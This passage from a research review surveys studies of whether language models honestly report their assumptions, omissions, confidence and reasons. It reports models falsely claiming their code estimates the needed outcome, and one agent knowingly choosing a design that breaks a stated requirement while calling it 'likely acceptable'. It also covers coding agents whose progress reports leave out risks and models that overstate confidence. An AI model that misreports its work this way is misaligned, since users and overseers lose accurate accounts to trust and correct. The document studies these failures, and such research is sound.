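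In 96.4 per cent of answers about mistakes, the models claimed that they explicitly admit an error when they revise their work after criticism. The average observed rate was 22.9 per cent, and this was the most common behaviour for only one of the 14 models. But the models sometimes made themselves look worse than they were. Most of their answers said that they present a first result without visibly checking it, which they did less often than they claimed. Song and colleagues therefore suggest only that a tendency to give desirable answers may explain some of the mismatches.

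### Finding assumptions in finished code

If a model hasn't stated its assumptions, someone can look for them in its output. Wu's system, AssumptionMiner, does this for programs. It prompts a language model with the request and the finished code to list every design decision that the request did not require, and a realistic alternative to each. The programmer can then revise an entry in the list, and the system rewrites only the parts of the code that it links to that entry.

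Wu lists two more choices in GPT-4o's program for finding two numbers with a given sum, besides the positions and the empty list described earlier. The program assumed that there would be exactly one valid pair, so it stopped at the first one it found. It also used extra memory to run faster, keeping a lookup table of the numbers it had seen instead of comparing every pair.

The lookup table makes the program faster, but it can also change the result when the assumption of a single pair is false. Suppose the list is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the target is 5, so that both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are valid. A program with a lookup table reads from the left, reaches 3, finds 2 already in the table, and returns 2 and 3. A program that compares each number with all the later ones finds 1 and 4 first. The note "I used a lookup table for speed" would be accurate, but on its own it wouldn't warn the programmer that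 the choice of method can change the result.

To measure how well models find such assumptions, Wu compared their lists with a reference list for each of the 180 tasks. Precision (P) is the share of a model's entries that match the reference list, and recall (R) is the share of the reference list that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On the lenient measure, an entry matches if it belongs to the same broad category as an unused reference entry, such as data format or error policy. Wu puts both the single pair and the empty list under error policy, so a model could get credit for one by naming the other. The strict measure also requires the two descriptions to have a similarity score, based on their meaning, above a cut-off. Wu set the cut-off using 30 pairs of descriptions, and the similarity score agreed with a human judgement on 24 of them.

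| Source of the list | Recall | Precision | F1, lenient | F1, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the code only | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| The DeepSeek and larger Qwen models combined | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.884 | 0.806 |

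GPT-4o's scores are probably inflated, because it also wrote the reference lists. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the lists for 30 of the tasks and kept 109 of the 111 entries. They judged only the entries GPT-4o had listed, so any assumptions it overlooked would still be missing. The other models' scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-4o as much as success at finding assumptions. All the models in the table date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

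The errors included both omitted and invented assumptions. In one case, a model missed that a program kept its user accounts only in memory, where they would disappear on restart. In another, it reported that login tokens expire after an hour, although the code contained no expiry. An invented assumption like this could do more harm than an omission, because it describes a protection that doesn't exist.

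Wu's preliminary tests also support stating assumptions over asking questions. On 30 tasks, a prompt that asked the model which questions it would raise before coding had an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.59 for the prompt that examined the finished code. The questions were often hypothetical and didn't correspond to choices in the program.

Finding an assumption in finished code doesn't show what led the model to write the code that way. AssumptionMiner needs only the request and the program, so it would work equally well on a program written by a different model or by a person. To find out whether the assumption that only one pair is valid influenced GPT-4o, an observer would have to add "there may be several valid pairs" to the request and run it again. If the same program came back, the assumption had no influence, and the model might have reproduced a familiar solution. Wu leaves open why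 a model makes a particular assumption.

A programmer deciding whether to use the code doesn't need that answer, because the list describes what the code requires. The answer matters more to someone who wants to know whether a clearer request would produce a better program.

### Naming a problem without fixing it

Programmers can check most of Wu's assumptions against what they wanted. The premises of a statistical method are harder to check, because a user may not know they exist. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models on analyses that depend on such premises. The models had to write programs that predict outcomes in child welfare, healthcare and employment, and explain their approach.

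In the child-welfare case, hotline staff decide which reports about children to investigate. They want to know how likely each child is to be reported again within six months if they don't investigate. Their records show which children were reported again, but an investigation often brings services that reduce the risk.

Suppose that an investigation cuts the chance of another report in a serious case from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, and that staff have investigated nine in ten serious cases. The records will show another report in 24 per cent of serious cases (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60). If milder cases, which staff rarely investigate, lead to another report 30 per cent of the time, a program trained on all the records will rank the milder cases as riskier. Staff who followed it would stop investigating the families that investigations had helped most.

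In Zhang and Coston's notation, Y is whether there was another report, X is the recorded details of the case, and T is 1 if staff investigated and 0 if they didn't. Y(0) is what would have happened without an investigation. The hotline needs the first of these averages, but a program trained on all the records estimates the second:

E[Y(0) | X] and E[Y | X]

One remedy is to train the program only on cases that staff did not investigate, which gives E[Y | X, T = 0]. In the example, this would correctly give 60 per cent for serious cases. But it works only if, among cases with the same recorded details, the decision to investigate was unrelated to the child's risk. If staff investigated whenever the caller sounded frightened and did not record it, the uninvestigated cases were safer than others with the same recorded details, and the program will underestimate the risk. The program also needs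 some uninvestigated cases of every kind to learn from.

To see whether models mention these premises, Zhang and Coston told them to use this remedy and explained why. They then counted how many of the responses that used a suitable method named at least one assumption behind it:

| Setting | Six models tested in August 2026 (%) | Five newer models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 4.0 | 36.0 |
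| Healthcare | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| Employment | 0.6 | 16.0 |
| All three | 2.4 | 21.1 |

More than half of the newer models' successes in child welfare came from Claude Opus 5.5, which named an assumption in 29 of its 30 responses. The other four newer models together did so in 25 of 120 responses.

The assumption probably didn't influence the code in this test, because the user had dictated the method. The hotline still needs to know that the estimate is valid only if staff chose cases for reasons in the record, but that statement, like "this plan needs a car", is a true statement about the result and doesn't describe how the model reached it.

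Another test gave the models less help. The prompt described the setting and the data and asked for a program to predict another report, but didn't say that the hotline needed the risk without an investigation. In 86 of the newer models' 150 child-welfare responses (57 per cent), the explanation acknowledged that past investigations had affected the recorded outcomes, but the code did nothing about it. From the published figures, the 150 responses divide like this:

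| What the response did | Number of responses |
|---|---|
| Described the problem and fixed it in the code | 34 |
| Described it, left the code unfixed and warned that the predictions weren't the risk without an investigation | 63 |
| Described it, left the code unfixed and gave no such warning | 23 |
| Neither described it nor fixed it | 30 |

The 63 responses with a warning are better described as honest reports of an unhelpful program than as mismatches between words and code, which is how Zhang and Coston treat both middle groups. The user had literally asked for a prediction of another report, and the models supplied it and explained what it left out. The models could have done better. When Zhang and Coston added a plain description of how investigations affect outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, the newer models almost always fixed the problem. With the shortest description,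 they used a suitable method in 448 of 450 responses across the three settings.

A warning in the explanation is also easily lost. Once the hotline installs the program, staff will see a risk score for each child but not the paragraph that said what the score leaves out.

The 23 responses without a warning are more troubling, since a reader who sees the problem described may think the code deals with it. False claims were rarer. Without the extra description, the newer models claimed to estimate the intended outcome when they didn't, or misdescribed their code while making that claim, in 5 of 450 responses. The older models did this more often, especially when the prompt described the situation (131 of 1,619 responses). One older model trained its program on all the cases, then told the user that the program ranked them by risk "if a case were not screened in", meaning if it were not investigated.

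These counts come from a language model that judged the explanations and the code. Its judgments of the code closely matched one author's, but the match was weaker on some measures of the explanations, so the split between 63 and 23 is approximate.

Users can't be relied on to catch what the explanation leaves out. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which AI agents were randomly assigned preferences about how to do an analysis. Expert analysts went along with the agent's preference in 86 per cent of the choices.

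### What coding agents leave out of their reports

An agent that works for an hour makes many more decisions than its user sees. The user relies on its occasional progress reports to judge whether to step in. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the work a reader could reconstruct from these reports.

They gave an agent 37 real bugs in public Python projects. For each bug, the agent investigated, wrote a fix, tested it and assessed the remaining risks, with a report after each stage. A language model then picked out facts from the full record of the session, including failed attempts, decisions and risks, and wrote questions about them. After filtering, there were 4,799 questions. The agent answered them in a copy of its own session, and a separate reader, also a language model, answered them from different parts of the record:

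| Who answered | Material available | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own session | 93.6 |
| Separate reader | The full record | 92.7 |
| Separate reader | Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6 |
| Separate reader | The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0 |

In one session, the agent worked on Django, a framework for building websites. It noticed that with certain custom user accounts, someone who changed their password and then opened the site on another device might get a server error instead of being logged out. The reports didn't convey this condition, so only a reader with the full record could say what would trigger the error.

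The gap remained even when the agent's fixes passed hidden tests. For 30 such fixes, the reader scored 57.1 per cent using the reports and 91.9 per cent using the full record, even though the agent had just been told to assess the remaining risks.

The agent's session contained the record, so it could look up the answers, and the separate reader with the same material did almost as well. The agent's 93.6 per cent is therefore not evidence of special insight into its own decisions. The result shows that the information was available and that the reports left much of it out.

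Many of the questions concerned details that a good report should leave out because no supervisor would miss them. Xu and colleagues therefore asked two language models to label a sample of 200 questions by whether the answer would matter to a supervisor. On the questions that both models considered relevant, the reader still scored only 55.3 per cent from the reports, against 91.4 per cent from the full record. When the researchers had a model rewrite the reports from the full record at about the same total length, the reader's score in that experiment rose from 67.2 to 75.5 per cent. Better selection and wording helped, but most of the missing information would have needed more space.

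Telling the agent which kinds of facts to include helped more. Xu and colleagues looked at facts that a reader couldn't infer from the existing reports. An ordinary extra summary let the reader recover 3.1 per cent of these facts. A summary aimed at the categories that reports usually neglect let the reader recover 60.2 per cent, but it was more than three times as long.

Many of the gaps were partial omissions. Two human annotators examined a sample of facts that the reader had failed to recover, and estimated that the reports mentioned between 55 and 59 per cent of them but gave too little detail. In another Django session, the agent had written two test scripts with different purposes. Its report referred to a "fake psql" test without identifying the scripts or explaining what each one did.

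Xu and colleagues took 99 such cases and added either a brief mention or supporting evidence to the report. The mention made no difference (−0.2 percentage points), while the evidence raised scores by 18.9 points compared with the mention. Both results are less surprising than they sound, because the reports already mentioned these facts and the researchers chose the evidence with the correct answers in view. But the comparison shows a weakness in measures that count mentions, including those used to test for planted cues. In the Django case, "This assumes standard user accounts" would count as disclosure, yet a supervisor could read it without suspecting that a password change might cause a server error.

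### Asking an open question

The agent answered well because the questions named the relevant facts. A supervisor who doesn't know about the custom user accounts can only ask something more general, such as "Did you depart from what I asked for?"

The answer may depend on how the user frames the question. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied cases where an agent considers a solution that meets a requirement, then justifies choosing one that doesn't. In one task, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to write a function that used new data to repair the fields in a dataset that had failed to convert, while preserving those that had converted correctly. The agent first planned to do that, but then settled on a design that could overwrite the good fields too, which it described in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving',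 but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

Wang and Zhang suggest that an agent in this position has nothing to confess, because it has already accepted its own reading of the requirement. So before the agent wrote any code, they sent it a message, apparently from the task's writers, asking it to advise them on any requirement it had concluded could be handled differently. The agent replied that its design violated a strict reading of the requirement. The researchers then told it that the task would stay as written and asked it to reconsider, and the code it then wrote passed all 69 tests.

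With this method, the agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49.6 per cent of 113 tasks. It completed 43.4 per cent when Wang and Zhang asked directly, without the advisory role, and the same share when they asked nothing. The difference is only seven tasks in a single run of each version, and the unmodified agent's results varied by about three percentage points between runs, so chance could account for some of it. Task completion is also an indirect measure of disclosure, because the conversation could have improved the code in other ways, such as by making the agent spend longer on its plan.

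A model invited to report departures can also report a great many. DeepSeek V4 Flash reported at least one in 105 of the 113 tasks, and 227 in total. On tasks where it reconsidered one or two, it completed 67.6 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the unmodified agent. On tasks where it reconsidered three or more, it completed 44.4 per cent, compared with 54.2 per cent for the unmodified agent. Wang and Zhang suggest that reconsidering many choices at once may help less when the plan depends on them. Some of the longer lists may also have included harmless choices, and the agent may have spoiled a sound plan by revising them.

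## Do stated confidence and hedges reflect the model's own uncertainty?

Stated confidence and hedges only partly reflect a model's own uncertainty. Stated confidence draws on an internal state that forms around the time the model finishes answering, but that state is a better predictor of whether the model will stand by its answer than of whether the answer is right. Hedges such as "probably" follow the model's uncertainty only loosely.

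A hedge, such as "probably" in "The castle is probably open on Saturday," is a short caveat that the model isn't sure of its claim. A model can misreport its uncertainty by hedging a claim it would repeat every time, or by flatly stating one it would contradict on the next run. To test for this, researchers compare how confident the model sounds with how often it is right, with how much its answers vary when they repeat the question, or with activity inside the network. These comparisons sometimes give different results.

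### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about opening hours, says each time that it is 60 per cent sure, and gets 60 of them right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because it matches the share of right answers. But a traveller can't use it to judge whether the answer about a particular castle is one of the right ones, since the model gives the same figure for right and wrong answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use a similar example to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

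The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that always states 60 per cent confidence scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. Yona and colleagues found that published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that scores 0.71 and gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5 per cent by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers. With a score of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28 per cent of them.

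Real confidence figures can look much like the fixed 60 per cent. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six models could attribute answers to authors of different ages. The models' confidence figures were much better at predicting which model had produced them than whether the answer was correct. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5.2. Claude Fable 5's confidence correlated weakly and positively with being right (0.12), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong.

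Trivia questions gave a much better result. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., 2026) tested two models from different families on 100 such questions. Their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, though these scores are imprecise because one model made only nine errors and the other eight. Stated confidence also depended on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked about the same answers again with equivalent prompts, the confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4 and 9 per cent of answers.

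### When a hedge is faithful

Calibration and discrimination both compare confidence with the truth. For faithfulness, the comparison has to be with the model's own state. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed such a measure. They ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how many of the new answers contradict the first. For a claim A and k new answers, the model's intrinsic confidence is:

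conf(A) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict A) / k

Decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give the claim from its wording alone, which a language model estimates. The faithfulness of a response is then:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)| over all its claims

If four of ten new answers say that the castle is closed on Saturdays, the model's intrinsic confidence that it is open is 0.6. The flat statement "the castle is open on Saturday" has a decisiveness of about 1, which is about 0.4 higher than that confidence, so its faithfulness is about 0.6. If readers take "probably open" to mean a 70 per cent chance, the difference is only 0.1 and the faithfulness is 0.9.

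A model that gives the same wrong opening hours on every run reflects its own uncertainty faithfully when it states them without a hedge. Yona and colleagues (2026) call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. They argue that faithful hedging is more achievable than eliminating errors, because a model can hedge faithfully without knowing which of its beliefs are true. It can also give an answer it is 60 per cent sure of, which a model that had to avoid every error would withhold. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues train models towards faithful hedging in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025).

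However, this definition misses many assumptions. If every new version of the Highland plan also uses a car, none contradicts the first, so the model counts as fully confident and has nothing to hedge, even though the plan rests on a guess about the user. Repeating the request reveals a guess only if the model sometimes guesses differently. Even then, a hedge like "probably" doesn't tell the user where the doubt comes from. Yona and colleagues recognise this second problem and want models to distinguish "It depends on what you meant by X" from "I do not recall X".

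### What a cMFG score can hide

A simple average of faithfulness favours models that are nearly always confident, because unhedged statements suit most of their answers. Researchers therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which groups answers by the model's intrinsic confidence and weights each level equally. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. A model whose decisiveness was unrelated to its confidence would score 0.5.

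That baseline is correct for a model that states everything flatly, but other strategies that ignore confidence do better. If intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula gives:

| How the model words every claim | cMFG |
|---|---|
| As certain | 0.50 |
| With random decisiveness between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| As fifty-fifty | 0.75 |

A model could score above the current range by attaching the same empty caveat to every claim, so a score of 0.7 doesn't prove that a model's hedges carry any information. To rule this out, researchers also need to check whether the model is more decisive when it is more confident.

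### Do hedge words have stable meanings?

Decisiveness depends on how people read a hedge, but a model might use hedges in its own way. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its intrinsic confidence was 0.9, a reader who knew this could still interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences containing it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence elsewhere.

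GPT-5's averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. A reader who had learned what its "likely" meant for one kind of question would often misread it for another.

Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets, largely because the rankings included sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these two models, the presence of a hedge is much more informative than the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

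Training a model to reason at length can add hedges without adding uncertainty. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two small models with versions trained on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on graduate-level questions, with internal confidence estimated from word probabilities and the network's internal states:

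| Model | Decisiveness before training | After | Internal confidence before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

After training, the models expressed more hesitation and corrected more of their own statements in writing, but their internal confidence rose slightly. Much of the added caution therefore doesn't seem to reflect actual uncertainty.

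That conclusion depends on how one measures internal confidence, though. In their wider study, Gani and colleagues used two other measures, one based only on word probabilities and one on how often the model would write a consistent next step if it tried again. For single steps, decisiveness correlated at 0.45 with the word probabilities, 0.21 with the measure in the table and 0.16 with the consistency of repeated steps. They didn't report the consistency measure for the comparison in the table, so repeated runs might have shown that some of the caution was genuine. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 30 models, also found only a weak link on average between stated and internal confidence for individual answers.

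### Where a stated confidence comes from

A model might make up a confidence figure when the user asks for one, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described schoolbook addition when asked how it had got its sum. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, and a request to rate its confidence, which ended in a colon. The model wrote its rating after the colon.

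In a model like Gemma, activity at each position can depend only on the text up to that point, so activity at the line break can't be a response to the request for confidence, which comes later. If the model worked out its confidence only when asked, there would be no confidence signal at the line break to alter.

The researchers calculated the average difference in activity between high- and low-confidence cases and added it at the line break, a technique called steering. This raised or lowered the rating the model later gave, while steering one position later had no effect. They also copied activity at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, even though the question and answer in the text hadn't changed.

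To trace how information reaches the rating, researchers blocked connections between positions in the text. When the colon had no direct access to the question and answer, about 10 per cent of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When the line break had no access to the answer, about 20 per cent changed, and blocking the colon's access to the line break had a similar effect in later layers. So the network apparently gathers information from the answer, stores an evaluation at the line break and retrieves it for the rating. The link between the line break and the colon was visible only with a short prompt. With a longer one, the information may have travelled through the words in between.

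The stored evaluation reflects more than how readily the model produced the answer. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words explained 10 per cent of the variation in ratings, and activity at the line break explained a further 38 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. They conclude that models evaluate their answers automatically. This may be slightly too strong, because the model was told at the start of the prompt that it would see an answer it had given before, which could have led it to evaluate that answer.

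### Why the figure is often too high

If a model evaluates its answers but still reports too much confidence, it may have a more accurate estimate that doesn't reach the report. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such an estimate in three small open models. They asked the models only to answer questions, and trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the network's activity, to predict how often a model would get each question right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

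They then asked the models only to state how confident they were of answering correctly, and trained a second probe to predict the stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes used almost unrelated directions in the network's activity, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Miao and Ungar infer that the model has information about its likely errors but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

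The low similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the activity has thousands of dimensions and probes can point in nearly perpendicular directions while making correlated predictions. When the researchers defined the directions by comparing average activity in high and low cases, the similarity reached 0.26. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, an effect they call "reasoning contamination". This suggests asking for the confidence figure separately. But the very high scores in the study by Meyer and colleagues came from confidence stated together with the answer, so the problem can't be universal.

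*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also attributes miscalibration to how the model reports its confidence. Probes recovered a well-calibrated internal confidence signal from a forecasting model whose stated probabilities distorted that signal. The probes also showed that the model's forecast was largely fixed before it began writing out its reasoning.

Another possibility is that some parts of the network push the figure up. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied cases where two small models were confident in a wrong answer. They replaced that answer with the right one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and selected the cases where this made the model much less confident. They traced most of the effect to fewer than 0.6 per cent of the connections in the network, and removing these eliminated at least 74 per cent of the models' internal preference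 for high figures over low ones.

Adjusting ten components in this circuit reduced Qwen2.5-3B's average calibration error on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111. This shows that the circuit inflates the model's stated confidence, but not that the model has a better estimate internally. Lowering every confidence figure towards the model's average accuracy would also improve calibration, and the fixed 60 per cent example shows that confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

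How often a model overstates its certainty can also depend on how it is asked to respond. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil that is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. Here the model should say that the pencil might be in the blue box. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14 per cent of such cases when completing a sentence, 27 per cent when it could answer "I don't know", and 80 per cent when rating its confidence from 1 to 5.

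Strengthening 20 internal features associated with uncertainty corrected 32 of the 34 errors in the sentences but only one of the 241 errors in the ratings. In this small model, verbal hedges were therefore much more trustworthy than numerical ratings. The test for ratings was strict, since only a 5 counted as certain, but the model gave a 5 in most of the uncertain cases.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

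Kumaran (2026) asks in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* whether stated confidence is best understood as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. The experiment has two stages, modelled on studies in which a rat makes a choice and then decides whether to wait for a possible reward. In the first stage, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence, either with one of ten labels such as "Almost certain" or with a number from 0 to 100. The prompt does not mention a second stage. In the second stage, the model sees its answer again and either commits to it, so that a fictitious user receives it, or abstains, so that the user receives "I don't know".

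Kumaran tested four models that answered directly (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four that reasoned first (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode). The questions ranged from factual ones to expert-level problems. For each set of ratings, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting the model's later decision and another for predicting whether the answer was right:

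decision–truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

For comparison, Kumaran calculated the same gap for the probability that the network gave to the option it chose. These are the results for the four models that answered directly, on two sets of questions:

| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Gap (range) | Gap (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
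| Number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

Stated confidence generally predicted the model's decision much better than it predicted the truth, while the option's probability predicted both about equally well. The median for numbers excludes Gemma 4 on one question set, where more than 98 per cent of its answers were "100". For the reasoning models, the gap for labels was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The ratings still carried some information about the truth, and every model abstained more often when its answer was wrong.

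A gap like this could arise even if the ratings were estimates of the chance of being right. If a model commits whenever it estimates that chance at more than 50 per cent, the estimate will perfectly predict whether it commits, but will predict whether it is right only as well as the estimate is accurate.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the option's probability could account for and examined what was left, the residual. Kumaran argues that the residual should predict nothing if the ratings were just a noisy version of the same evidence about correctness. For labels, the residual predicted the later decision (median AUROC 0.64, where 0.5 is chance) but not correctness (0.49). In the reverse test, the part of the option's probability that the labels couldn't account for still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

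This analysis can't fully distinguish readiness to commit from a mistaken belief. If a model wrongly judges an answer to be right, and the same mistake affects its second-stage decision, the residual will predict the decision but not whether the answer is correct. Some agreement between the stages is also to be expected, because the same model judges the same answer in both. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and claims only that stated confidence is tied more closely to the model's readiness to commit to an answer than to whether the answer is correct.

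Evidence from inside Gemma 4 supports this narrower claim. Kumaran trained probes on activity just after the answer, where Kumaran and colleagues had found the stored evaluation in Gemma 3. The model hadn't yet seen the request to commit or abstain, but the probes predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. They predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The cases also formed two distinct clusters, the smaller containing 15.7 per cent, close to the 15.3 per cent in which the model later abstained. The decision was much harder to predict at the end of the question, before the answer (AUROC 0.68), so most of this signal appeared only once the model had answered.

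Kumaran tested whether this state affects the decision by steering Gemma 4 while it was deciding. The steering used the direction in the network's activity that separated high from low stated confidence, after removing what it shared with the equivalent direction for the option's probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. Steering along the direction specific to the option's probability also changed decisions, so the decision depends on more than one signal. Kumaran didn't run this test on Gemma 3, where the two directions overlapped too much to separate cleanly.

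The steering result suggests that the stated figure and the decision draw on the same internal state, not that stating a high figure makes the model commit. "I'm 90 per cent sure the castle is open" may faithfully report that the model is ready to put the castle in the plan, even if the castle is closed. The traveller, however, will read the figure as the chance that the castle is open.

### Where the findings conflict

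Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored state as a rich evaluation of answer quality, while Kumaran describes it as readiness to commit. These descriptions are compatible if much of what the evaluation adds to word probabilities doesn't help identify right answers. There was a sign of this in the earlier study, where the average probability of the answer's words predicted correctness slightly better than Gemma 3's own rating did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71).

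The studies disagree more seriously about whether models have an accurate estimate to report. Miao and Ungar could predict accuracy well from the model's activity before it answered, whereas Kumaran's probe at a similar point was close to chance (0.53). The questions may explain some of the difference, because a probe can succeed by detecting which questions are hard, and this helps more when a set mixes easy and hard ones. The ratings also differed, since Miao and Ungar's confidence-only prompt had the model rate its confidence on a question it hadn't answered, while Kumaran's had it rate its confidence in a particular answer.

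Yona and colleagues doubt that models always contain the information needed to tell their errors from their knowledge. If they are right, better reporting can't remove every confident error. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) provide some support in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with an error planted in an earlier step. Probes detected the error almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether it would make the final answer wrong. The models' stated confidence took one of two extreme values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at each.

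The commitment finding implies that asking a model "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check its answer. A model that was ready to commit to an answer will probably say yes, whether or not it is right.

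## Does a model have access to what drives its answers?

Models have some access to their own internal states, but it is unreliable, and there is little evidence that it covers the causes of ordinary answers.

A model could correctly explain its answer either by reading some trace of the computation that produced it or by inferring a likely reason from the text, as an outsider would. Suppose a user asks why the Highland plan involves so much driving, and the model replies that it assumed the user had a car. The model may have read this from such a trace, but anyone who read the itinerary could have said the same. The two methods give different results when the real cause is unusual. An outsider would be unlikely to guess, for example, that the model chose the inn on Skye because it came first in the search results.

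### The human precedent

Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their judgements, and instead explain them using common theories about what makes people like things. In several experiments, observers who only read about a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

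Later psychologists narrowed this conclusion. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that each participant in such experiments sees only one condition, while the researchers can compare many people across conditions. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to during a task fairly accurately, and that they make errors mostly when asked about information they never attended to. Newell and Shanks suggested in 2014 that position may have affected the shoppers only indirectly. A shopper who looks from left to right and settles on the last pair for its quality may be right to give quality as the immediate reason.

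Smith and Miller's objection applies to language models too. A model given a request that includes the brother's praise of Skye does not also process the same request without it. Even with perfect access to its own activity, the model would have a record only of what it computed, not of what it would have answered without the praise, and a claim about influence requires both.

### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

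Researchers call a model's access to its own states privileged if it gives the model information that an outside observer with the same evidence doesn't have. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed the standard test for this. They fine-tuned a model on facts about its own behaviour, then asked it to predict properties of its response to a hypothetical prompt, such as whether the itinerary in the running example would start with a castle. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model knew only what those facts revealed, the second should have predicted the first's behaviour equally well. But each model tested this way predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, and with better calibration, on datasets that neither had seen in training.

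This is evidence that a model has privileged access to its own behaviour, but not that it has access to the causes of that behaviour. A model could predict its answer by partly computing it, just as a person can predict their order by imagining the menu. It could then predict that it would choose Skye without being able to report that the brother's remark had changed its answer.

*Would this change your answer?* applied the same test to questions that bear more directly on influence, asking whether a given change to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on data about themselves and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own, so the test found no sign of privileged access. According to the paper, earlier results on planted hints conflict, with Binder and colleagues finding no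 privileged access and Li and colleagues finding it in 2026.

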